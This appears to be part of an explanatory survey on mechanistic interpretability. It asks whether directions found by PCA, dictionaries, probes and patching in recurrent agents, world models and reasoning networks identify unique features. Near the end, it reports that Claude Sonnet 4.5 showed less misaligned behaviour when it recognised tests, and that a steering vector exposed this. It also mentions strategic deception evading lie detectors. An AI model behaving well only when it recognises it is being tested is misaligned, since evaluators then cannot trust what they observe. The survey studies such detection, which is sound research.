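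The answer also depends on which effect the researcher measures. Patil and colleagues measured how badly a network violated its differential equation after they removed a latent. At the fourth layer of the network for the Schrödinger equation, removing the latents that best matched physical quantities increased the violation about 3.5 times as much as removing controls with equal effects on the solution. For the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a travelling front, removing the matched latents increased the violation only about a tenth as much as removing the controls, even though these latents still matched their physical quantities well. Ranking latents by this effect would have put the matched latents above the controls for the Schrödinger equation but below them for Fisher–KPP.

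### Does an equal effect mean the same feature?

Two sets of directions can have identical effects even if no direction appears in both. Patching along several perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1 changes the state by

Σᵢ (vᵢ·(s − h))vᵢ

where h is the current state and s is the source state. This sum is the part of s − h that lies in the space the directions span, and it is the same for any perpendicular axes in that space. In the toy agent, patching h1 and h2 together has exactly the same effect as patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 together, for every pair of states and at every later step. Similar scores for PCA and plain coordinates in *MIB* may therefore mean that both masks selected nearly the same space.

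The physics networks are a real example of dictionaries with similar activations and different directions. Patil and colleagues trained dictionaries from different seeds and found that each latent's activations had an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with those of its closest match in another dictionary. But when latents were matched one-to-one, their directions had an average cosine of only about 0.27, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries. In the last hidden layer of a network with one output, two latents with the same activations have identical effects if the output has the same slope along both directions, even if the directions otherwise differ.

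Dictionaries with similar average scores can still have different effects. Two of Kendiukhov's dictionaries, which differed only in their seed, recovered 62.8% and 63.9% of the lost brightness. Each figure summarises 192 objects, and the two dictionaries' vectors could have recovered more brightness in different objects. Two dictionaries could also get the same RAVEL score if one changed the intended fact more often and the other did less damage to other facts.

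Directions that score about the same on one test can differ on another. Korznikov and colleagues compared a trained dictionary with a version of it that had a cosine limit of 0.8. The two had nearly equal editing scores at layer 12, but the trained dictionary explained more of the variance. It was also more accurate at predicting a concept from five latents, at 0.85 compared with 0.72.

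## Directions in a memory that is rewritten at every step

Adding a vector to a recurrent agent's hidden state also affects later steps, because the network computes each state from the previous one. Each update can change the vector's length and direction, so two directions that pass the same test at one step may have different effects ten steps later.

### What an update does to a direction

Let J₀ be the Jacobian of the update at the current step, and let J₁, J₂ and so on be the Jacobians at later steps. A small edit v becomes J₀v after one step and J₁J₀v after two. After k steps it has become

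vₖ = Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀v

If gₖ is the gradient of an output at that step, the edit changes the output by about gₖ·vₖ.

An edit can fade or grow when every step multiplies it by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, 35% of the edit remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. With a factor of 1.1, the edit is 2.6 times its original size after ten steps and 117 times after fifty.

An edit's direction can also rotate from step to step. Suppose a memory of two numbers changes from (a, b) to (−b, a) at each step. An edit along (1, 0) points along (0, 1) after one step and along (−1, 0) after two, and returns to (1, 0) after four. A researcher who always measured along (1, 0) would get 1, 0, −1 and 0, which average to zero. Steering by adding (1, 0) at every step would also mislead, because the edits from four successive steps cancel.

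Directions can also merge, as when the toy agent's h3 moves into h1. Once two edits have produced the same state, no later test can distinguish them.

### Testing now, later or over many steps

Suppose an agent's memory holds two numbers, a and b. The output is a − b, and each update replaces a with a + b and b with 0. Adding 1 to a raises the current output by 1, while adding 1 to b lowers it by 1. From the next step on, both edits raise the output by 1, so a researcher who measured only later outputs could not tell the two directions apart.

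The opposite can happen if the output is a + b, where a stays constant and b halves at every step. Adding 1 to a or to b has the same effect now, but after ten steps the effects are 1 and about 0.001. A test that records every output from the edit onwards would distinguish the directions in both examples. Averaging those outputs can give different directions the same result, though. In the rotating memory, every direction has an average effect of zero over four steps.

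Gradients can miss delayed effects because researchers often stop passing them back after a fixed number of steps to save computing resources. If an agent stores a cue for ten steps before turning, and the gradients go back only five, the cue's attribution is exactly zero, even though removing the cue would change the turn.

Chen and Liu write the Jacobian of an eight-step prediction as a stack of eight blocks. The block for step k multiplies k update Jacobians and then applies the derivative of the output. A calculation that stopped after three steps would omit the last five blocks and so miss every effect that starts at step four or later.

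### A velocity edit in a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will change. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent world model on a simulation of two discs that bounce off the walls of a square arena and off each other. In the main experiment, the model receives five observations, misses two and receives one more. It then predicts the next twelve steps without further observations.

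The researchers wanted to know whether an edit to the state could make the model predict what would have happened if a disc had been moving differently. For comparison, they ran the model with the changed velocity in its last observation. This counterfactual run shows how the model responds when it receives the new velocity in the normal way.

To build the edit, they took 1,024 examples and subtracted the original state from the counterfactual one. They kept the four perpendicular directions that captured most of these differences, using PCA without subtracting the mean. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the edit is

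h′ = h + Uc

A linear map computes the four amounts in c from the requested velocity change and the discs' current positions and velocities. The researchers apply the edit once and do not correct the state afterward.

In Liu and Chen's tests, four was the smallest number of directions that met the criteria they had set in advance. They interpret the four directions as a way to get an edit into the model, not as evidence that its 192-number state has only four dimensions.

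Chen and Liu then followed the edit through time. At each step they subtracted the unedited state from the edited one and measured how much of the difference lay in the original four-dimensional space. They also used the Jacobians of the unedited run to transport the four directions forward, and measured how much of the difference lay in the space that the transported directions span. The table gives shares of the squared length, as ranges over three trained models:

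| Space | After 1 step | After 12 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original four directions | 0.8–13.7% | 1.4–10.6% |
| Transported directions | 86.9–97.4% | 87.8–98.3% |

The edit initially lies entirely in the original space. Four random directions out of 192 would capture about 2.1% on average, so at least one model's original directions did worse than chance after one step. These figures come from the examples that the researchers used to build the edit. On separate examples, across nine trained models, the transported space captured 90.7% to 98.7%.

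Calculus partly explains the high share in the transported space, because a small enough edit would stay in that space exactly, whatever the network had learned. The result also shows that an edit large enough to redirect the prediction still behaves much like a small one. It doesn't show that the model reserves a four-dimensional part of its memory for velocity.

Chen and Liu also tested whether the transported edit still worked. At a later step, they took the unedited state, added the edit that the Jacobians predicted, and let the model continue. A score of 0 means the result was no closer to the counterfactual prediction than the unedited run, and 1 means it was as close as the run with the original edit. They tested nine models on examples with and without changes in contact between the discs, which gives 18 combinations. The median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 of the 18 were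 above 0.85.

The transported edit was compared with three controls of the same length: the edit with its sign reversed, the same velocity change for the other disc, and a different direction from the same four-dimensional space. The last control is demanding because it tests whether the direction within the space matters. Sixteen of the 18 combinations passed every check. In the other two, the transported edit scored 1.03 and 0.97 but failed some of the checks for specificity and for a clear effect of the original edit. A direction can therefore be easy to follow through time without being specific to the requested change.

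The main result also held in three copies of a different recurrent network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 384 numbers in its state. The transported space captured 93.6% to 99.7% of the difference, and the scores were 0.89 to 0.99. The LSTM needed six directions instead of four, so the number of directions depends on the network as well as the task. For the LSTM, Chen and Liu took the edit from the real counterfactual state instead of predicting it.

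### Where local gradients worked and failed

To find out which directions affect the predictions, Chen and Liu combined the model's next eight predictions, of eight numbers each, into one list of 64 numbers. The Jacobian of this list has 64 rows and 192 columns, so at least 128 independent directions have no first-order effect on the predictions.

The researchers used the Jacobian to predict the effects of edits along 52 directions at each state, then compared the predictions with the effects of real edits. The directions included the four with the strongest predicted effects, four null directions, the four original edit directions, and 32 random directions with the most sensitive part removed. Each test edit was a tenth as long as the velocity edit.

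The forecasts ranked the real effects almost perfectly, with median rank correlations of 0.9994 to 0.9999. With 52 directions, swapping seven pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9994. But the ranking used only the overall size of the change in the predictions, so a direction that speeds up one disc could tie with one that slows down the other.

Forecasts for the full-size edit were much worse. Chen and Liu divided the size of the forecast error by the size of the real change, so 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is as bad as forecasting no change. These are the median errors:

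| Trained model | No contact between discs | Edit changes contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.62 |

For the first model, forecasting no change would usually have been more accurate when the edit affected contact. This is probably because a small velocity change leaves the discs on course to collide, while the full change makes them miss. The slope at the original velocity doesn't capture that difference.

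The Jacobian also changed considerably between the original and edited states. When Chen and Liu averaged the Jacobian's predictions over 33 points between the two states, the error fell to a few millionths, as expected from the completeness of integrated gradients. Each gradient was accurate near the point where they computed it, but the gradient at the original state poorly predicted the effect of the whole edit.

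The transported edits succeeded despite this failure because the transport test uses the linear forecast only to construct a later state. The real network then computes the rest of the prediction, including any collisions. The full-size test replaces that whole computation with one linear calculation.

### What could "the velocity direction" mean?

When the edit is made, Liu and Chen's map adds the same vector to the state for each extra unit of requested change in a given velocity component. Each trained model therefore has four fixed directions for writing velocity at that step, one for each component. One step later, the resulting change in the state points in an almost entirely different direction, which depends on the path of the discs.

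It may be better to think of the velocity direction as a rule that gives a vector for each state and time. There is a matching rule for reading directions. If gₖ is the gradient of an output with respect to the state at step k, the gradient with respect to the state at the time of the edit is

g₀ = J₀ᵀJ₁ᵀ … Jₖ₋₁ᵀgₖ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. It follows that

g₀·v₀ = g₁·v₁ = … = gₖ·vₖ

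The writing direction moves forward through the Jacobians and the reading direction moves backward. Both may turn at every step, but their dot product stays the same.

In the rotating memory, suppose the output is the first number two steps from now. An edit along (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) after one step and (−1, 0) after two. The matching reading directions are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0), so the dot product of the edit and the reading direction is −1 each time. With a fixed reading direction, the dot product would change from step to step.

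A claim about the velocity direction therefore has to specify the time of the edit, the state and the later output. Even then, the direction isn't unique, because there are 128 or more null directions.

The edit can also change which directions are most sensitive. Chen and Liu compared the most sensitive directions in the original, edited and counterfactual states, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit raised the overlap with the counterfactual state by 0.08 to 0.10 in two models, but by less than 0.01 in the third. A reading direction that fits the original state may therefore fit the edited one less well.

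### Moves stored in channels

The Sokoban agent's memory also changes at every step, but its architecture makes the changes easier to follow. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, some box-probe edits seem to have failed because they required pushes that would have trapped a box. The researchers therefore also tried the three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the box probe's score from 49% to 82.5% and the agent probe's from 7% to 20.7%.

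The edits often had no lasting effect. In an almost empty level, the researchers used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route, so a probe can control the next move without replacing the plan. The researchers suggest that editing only the current square leaves contradictory information about the other squares.

They also trained sparse autoencoders on part of the state, the 32 numbers that each layer outputs at each square. Every interpretable latent they found had a matching single channel. The channels detected the direction of the agent's next move better than the latents did, with F1 scores 5.9 points higher on average. Where they give both scores, the largest gap was for left moves, with 85.1 for the channel and 76.2 for the latent. For target locations, the scores were almost equal, with 97.8 for the channel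 and 98.0 for the latent.

A probe that combined all the channels of a layer did about as well as the best single channel. This is good evidence that detecting these properties didn't require a dictionary. The comparison covers only detection, and the average gap covers only the four moves, so this doesn't show that channels are better for editing.

Editing was part of the later study. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used their channel labels to choose edits that should make the agent take a different action. The table gives the share of cases in which this worked, with the earlier probe results for comparison:

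| What they edited | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Next-action channels, after pooling across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

They argue that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for agent movement support this. For box movement, the channels' advantage over the probe is small, and their error ranges overlap.

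The next-action channels score highest, but they don't hold the long-term plan. They collect the result of planning just before the network chooses a move, so editing them is almost the same as editing the output. Ranking directions by their effect on the next action would therefore put these channels above the ones that store later moves.

### Moves that wait their turn

Some channels affect the agent only after a delay. For example, when two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the agent stores the earlier move in a short-term channel and the later one in a long-term channel. While the earlier move is pending, its channel keeps a gate almost closed, which stops the later move from entering the short-term channel for its own direction. After the agent makes the first move, the gate opens and the later move enters that channel.

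A test of the current action could therefore miss the long-term channel entirely. Even a gradient taken over several steps might miss it, because a nearly closed gate lets very little gradient through. The researcher would have to follow the agent past the first move, or remove the signal that closes the gate.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that carry moves from one state to the next. In a path channel, these weights extend a planned route by copying activation to the next square in the channel's direction. Weaker connections to other channels let the route turn. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Competing directions at the same square suppress one another. The vector that represents a planned route changes from step to step, but the change can be read as a path growing square by square.

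Several edits support this account. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent normally settles on one. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. When they forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 helped the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

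We learn more from these tests than we would from steering a channel, because another direction might produce the same next move, but to pass them it would also have to reproduce the way routes grow, turn and disappear. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained from different seeds.

### Why the architecture favours channels

As with the neurons discussed earlier, part of the reason is that the network applies its gates and nonlinear functions to each number separately. One such function, tanh, squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Applying tanh to (1, 0) gives (0.76, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.54, 0.54). Rotating first and then applying tanh gives (0.61, 0.61). Even if the other weights changed to match, a general rotation of the channels would therefore change what the network computes, while reordering them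 would not.

Convolution adds another restriction because the network applies the same weights at every square. A channel that marks downward pushes on one part of the board usually marks them elsewhere too, so a researcher can label 96 channels instead of studying the thousands of entries in the state one by one.

The encoder, which processes the image before it reaches the memory, has no such preferred axes. It consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear function between them, so changing the coordinates between them doesn't change the result. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the encoder's weights by the weights leading into the memory and interpreted only the product.

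The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, and another 29 combine several directions of movement. Several channels can also represent the same move, with three for boxes moving up and six for boxes moving down. When the researchers used a linear model to predict channel activations from the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels. They regard these as lower bounds because the model leaves out much of how the activations develop.

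### Decodable variables in a reasoning model

A recurrent memory can also contain a lot of readable information without an obvious set of directions to edit. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The low-level state changes several times for each change to the high-level one. In their tests, the model ran 16 rounds of updates before giving its final answer.

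The first edits changed whole states. On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero at the first round lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 26.0 points at the last round. After an early edit, the network has many more updates to repair the damage, so the measured importance of a state depends on when the researcher edits it.

Which state had the larger effect also depended on the kind of edit. On mazes, setting the high-level state to zero at every round lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 points for the low-level state. But when the researchers replaced a state with one from another maze, the low-level state had the larger effect for most of the run. From the fifth round onwards, replacing it invalidated 43% to 56% of valid paths, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round. This may be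 because the low-level state carries the path between rounds and the high-level state is needed to produce the answer.

Linear probes could read many properties from both states. At the last round, they detected violations of Sudoku's row, column and box rules with about 88% accuracy. They detected whether a maze answer contained a valid path with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level one. These figures should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the same answer, which could also be high if one answer is much more common.

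Removing the probe directions barely affected performance, and no more than removing random directions did. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network doesn't specially depend on the probe directions. It is safer to conclude only that ablating the direction a probe reads doesn't necessarily remove the property, because other directions may still carry it and later updates may restore it.

Next they trained sparse autoencoders and removed 50 latents at a time, either those with the largest activations or a random selection. The table gives the average change in percentage points, compared with an unedited run:

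| Task and measure | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences between the top and random sets was statistically significant. The researchers infer that the network's computation is spread across its state and doesn't depend on a small set of features.

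The two edits could also have nearly equal effects because imperfect reconstruction causes most of the change in both. Each edit encodes the state, sets the chosen latents to zero and continues from the decoded result, so it includes any damage from reconstruction. If the dictionary is sparse, most of the 50 random latents should already be zero in a given state, and removing them should do little. Encoding and decoding the state without removing any latents would measure the effect of reconstruction alone.

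Another limitation is that Rodrigues and Kang ranked latents by activation size rather than by their effect on the output. They propose ranking by attribution as future work. Their results are good evidence against this ranking, but weaker evidence that no small set of directions matters.

The researchers also considered whether the training method was responsible. The published HRM was trained with gradients from only the last update of each state in a round. They trained one new model this way and another with gradients through all the updates in a round. Removing the top 50 latents lowered the first model's score by 1.6 points and the second's by 29.6. Removing random latents lowered the scores by 1.4 and 29.6. The training method greatly changed the size of the effect, but removing the top latents still did not clearly do more damage than removing random ones. A shared reconstruction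 error would also produce a near-perfect tie like the one in the second model.

The shortened gradient would also affect attribution. If a researcher reused the training code unchanged, the attribution scores would leave out everything that an earlier round contributed through memory.

### A subspace that carries what an agent has learned

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a part of memory that does seem to hold what an agent needs. They trained recurrent agents on mazes and video games. In the maze task, the agent sees only the nine squares around it and attempts the same maze several times. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts.

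After some exploration, the agents usually settled into a fixed route, and their hidden states began to trace a closed loop. When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state, it generally returned to the same loop, though recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving characters. In randomly initialised networks, small disturbances grew instead.

If every small disturbance to the state fades, the gradient over a long enough horizon is close to zero for every direction. A larger edit can still move the agent to a different loop, and so to a different route. Near-zero gradients therefore don't show that nothing in memory has a lasting effect.

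To compare loops with routes, Li and colleagues represented each loop by its average state, which removes the movement around the loop. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each dataset, along which the data correlate most strongly. The first ten pairs had correlations above 0.7. In a random network constrained to produce the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the first three pairs.

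They then tested the leading directions as a group. They copied the hidden state of an agent that had already learned the best route into another agent, but kept only the part in the shared subspace and randomised the rest. The second agent skipped most of its exploration, and the most common time to settle on the route fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomised only the shared subspace, the advantage disappeared.

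The agent retained what it had learned when one edit kept only the subspace, and lost it when the other scrambled only the subspace. The test measured behaviour over many steps, so a subspace that affected only the next action would not have passed.

Keeping or scrambling a whole subspace doesn't distinguish one set of axes inside it from another. Li and colleagues found that nearby positions in the subspace correspond to routes of similar length and orientation, but the edits don't establish whether the agent stores length and orientation along separate directions, or whether it uses either as a separate quantity.

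## What a claim to have found a feature requires

Li and colleagues' edits support a claim about a subspace. Many studies go further and name a single direction. Their usual argument combines several kinds of evidence:

1. A method such as PCA, a learned dictionary or a probe proposed the direction v.
2. Changing the state along v changes the agent's behaviour as expected.
3. v has a high attribution for that behaviour.
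4. Therefore the agent represents the property by v.

All three premises can be true when the conclusion is false, because other directions may satisfy them equally well. The argument also needs the premise that no direction outside a stated class does as well as v on the same tests.

### The missing premise

The premise is that every candidate direction that passes the tests counts as the same as v. To make this exact, a researcher has to specify the candidates, the tests, the pass mark, and which directions count as the same as v (for example, those within ten degrees of it).

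It fails badly for the toy agent. Suppose v is the h1 axis and the test is how much a step of length 1 along a direction raises the next output. About 21% of all directions in the three-dimensional state do at least as well as v. A researcher who compared only h1 and h3, and tested only the current output, would find that h1 does much better, but only because the comparison left out h2.

Random directions can't test the premise in a large state, because they barely align with the gradient. Yet it is easy to construct a rival. If v has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient's direction ĝ, then

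v = 0.1ĝ + 0.995u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to ĝ. Replacing u with any other such vector leaves the first-order effect unchanged, and the new direction can have a cosine of only 0.01 with v. So the researcher has to look for rivals deliberately, as in the search that found more than 800 code-writing vectors. Finding a rival refutes the premise. Finding none supports it only as far as the search was a good one.

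The conclusion also names a property, and it can name the wrong one even if v is the right direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a component inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that it stands for. They call these the vehicle and the content. Suppose an agent always sees a light and hears a tone on the same side. A direction that tracks that side could stand for the side of the light, the tone or both, and we can tell which only from episodes where the light and the tone are on opposite sides.

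### Four claims of increasing strength

"The agent represents the cue by v" can mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Changing the state along v changes the behaviour predictably | Edits on new inputs, with controls for size and side effects |
| Subspace | The network carries the property in a particular subspace | Swapping the subspace between runs transfers the property, and swapping the rest does not |
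| Direction | Within that subspace, the network uses v to carry the property | Evidence of normal use, and tests on which every rival direction does worse |
| Unit | v is a basic part of the network's computation | Evidence that later steps use v as a whole, without splitting it or needing it in a fixed combination |

A control claim should include how often the edit fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering on 36 datasets, each for a different behaviour. Steering worked better when the states with and without the behaviour formed well-separated groups along the steering direction. When the groups overlapped, the average effect was smaller and the edit had the opposite of the intended effect on more inputs. Plotting the recorded states along v can therefore show, before any steering, whether the edit is likely to be unreliable.

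For a subspace claim, let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace. The two edits to compare are

h′ = h + P(s − h) and h″ = h + (I − P)(s − h)

where s is a state from a run with the other cue and I is the identity matrix. The first should produce the other run's behaviour and the second should leave the behaviour alone. The subspace also has to be small, since the whole state always passes. In the toy agent, the plane spanned by (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) passes for every output at every step. If the recorded states vary in all directions, no other plane does. Evidence can therefore single out a subspace even when many directions inside it remain possible.

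A direction claim requires evidence that the network normally uses v. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three criteria for such use that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates misrepresentation with a network that compares facial expressions. If an internal variable marks two different expressions as the same, that mistake can help explain a wrong answer.

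A researcher could test v without editing the agent's memory by collecting episodes in which the agent turned the wrong way. If the reading along v had the wrong sign before most of these turns, and the readings along rival directions did not, that would favour v.

The criteria are in dispute. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation requirement and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that even well-formatted information in one brain area may not count as a representation if it is never available to the rest of the system. Even if all three criteria are kept, several directions can meet them at once. If a cue raises both h1 and h2 in the toy agent, both axes carry information about the cue and both affect the turn.

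Leask and colleagues require the units in a unit claim to be unique, complete and indivisible. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one privileged set of such units. In biology, a neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation and a process involving many ion channels in another, and neither level is the true one. On this view, a latent that splits in a larger dictionary may just be replaced by a finer description. Anyone making a unit claim then has to name the computation in which v acts as a unit. Some candidates still fail at every level, such as the latent for a red door that no later step uses.

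### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could count how many explanations pass the usual criteria. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons, and one output for each logic gate it had to learn. They searched in two ways:

- They enumerated the network's circuits, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept those that still gave every right answer. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activations.
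- They started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. A placement passed if it got a perfect score on the swapping test described earlier.

In the XOR network mentioned earlier, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm search found 159 perfect placements for just two algorithms, not counting those that a more general placement covered.

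Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, as k rose from 2 to 5, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one algorithm placement, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

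The counts show that perfect scores don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't measure how much the explanations differ. A working circuit may still work with a spare neuron added, and the two versions count separately because Méloux and colleagues define explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

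Some of the surplus may also come from weak tests. Deleting everything outside a circuit tests only whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, so if a network has two circuits that can each produce it, both pass.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by some of the same researchers, examines such a case. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

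The paper treats an explanation as an estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong like any other. An interpretability task then consists of a set of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

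In the paper's smallest example, the input X is 0 or 1. Two internal values, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. On normal inputs, an explanation that keeps A alone, B alone or both always predicts the right output. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because A alone and B alone are the same size. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. The same edit to B rules out the explanation that keeps only A, so only the one that keeps both remains.

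Adding questions can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For directions in memory, the questions are edits and measurements. In the toy agent, measuring the current output as well as the next one distinguishes h3 from the other two entries, and adding ablation can distinguish those two from each other.

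A second recommendation is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. Linear probes trained on each layer of the language model BERT told positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT.

An untrained recurrent network can hold traces of recent observations, so a researcher who decodes a cue from an agent's state should try the same decoder on untrained agents. If decoding works better on the trained agent than on each of 20 untrained ones, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That would be evidence that training improved the memory of the cue, but it wouldn't rule out other directions in the trained agent that pass the same tests.

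### Proposals to disclose assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask researchers to publish this kind of information. Joshi and colleagues want each study to specify the quantity it estimates, the edits it allows, and the hypotheses its evidence can't distinguish. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort claims into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case.

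The paper's example is refusal in a language model. If activations at one layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If editing those activations changes the refusal rate, the researcher can conclude that the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found "the refusal mechanism".

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as very hard to support. Such claims are easier to support for networks in one respect, because a researcher can rerun an agent from the same state with the same observations, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. After an edited turn, for example, the agent would normally see different things.

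They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence. These are possible overstatements, because the method assigns a level to common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a protocol with five requirements:

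1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A large patching effect, for example, is a validation result. To conclude that the network normally uses the patched direction, a researcher also has to assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, and the size of the effect doesn't show whether it did.

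In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They report the same result for a set of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The coders also judged that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, used a validation score in place of an argument for the causal claim. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new sections with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

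### Does a useful direction have to be unique?

Pragmatists reply that researchers can do valuable work without finding the one correct decomposition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They recommend judging methods by how well they perform on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal.

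The main example is Anthropic's test of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They could use the vector to expose a problem with the tests without proving that no other vector would have exposed it.

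Nanda and colleagues also found that classifiers built from a few dictionary latents mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. They had predicted an improvement because they expected the latents to be closer to the model's real concepts. The team had spent months improving reconstruction scores but had learned little from this about whether dictionaries would be useful.

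This is a good case for control claims, but treating the 8% as an estimate of how the model behaves outside tests also requires assuming that the vector reduced recognition without encouraging misconduct in some other way. Two vectors that suppressed recognition equally well might produce different rates of misconduct, and the estimate would then depend on which one the researchers had used.

Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the goal. Nanda and colleagues accept this danger. They note that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

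The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A researcher doesn't have to rule out every alternative to v, as long as the alternatives that pass the tests would give the same results as v in the intended use. That use determines how much ambiguity is harmless. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for linear classification, any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates is acceptable. For steering, mixing within the subspace for one concept may be acceptable, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separate coordinates. They leave open whether these conditions are enough in practice.

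Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Rival directions in memory are usually less alike, since they have produced the same results only on the tests run so far and may produce different results on the next one.

### When an inert difference matters

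The strongest argument for ignoring rival directions applies when two directions differ only by a vector that has no effect on behaviour. If w is v plus such a vector, choosing w instead of v seems harmless.

Consider an agent with two numbers in memory, a and b, whose score for turning left is a. In familiar corridors b has no effect. Let v = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so that they differ only in b. The table compares them in familiar corridors and in four other situations:

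| Situation | Quantity | With v | With w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering in familiar corridors | Change in score | +1 | +1 |
| Monitoring the state (1, −3), which has a score of 1 | Reading | 1 | −2 |
| New corridors, where the score is a − 2b | Change in score | +1 | −1 |
| Longer corridors, after the memory adds b to a | Change in score | +1 | +2 |
| Retrained agent, with a score of a + 0.5b | Change in score | +1 | +1.5 |

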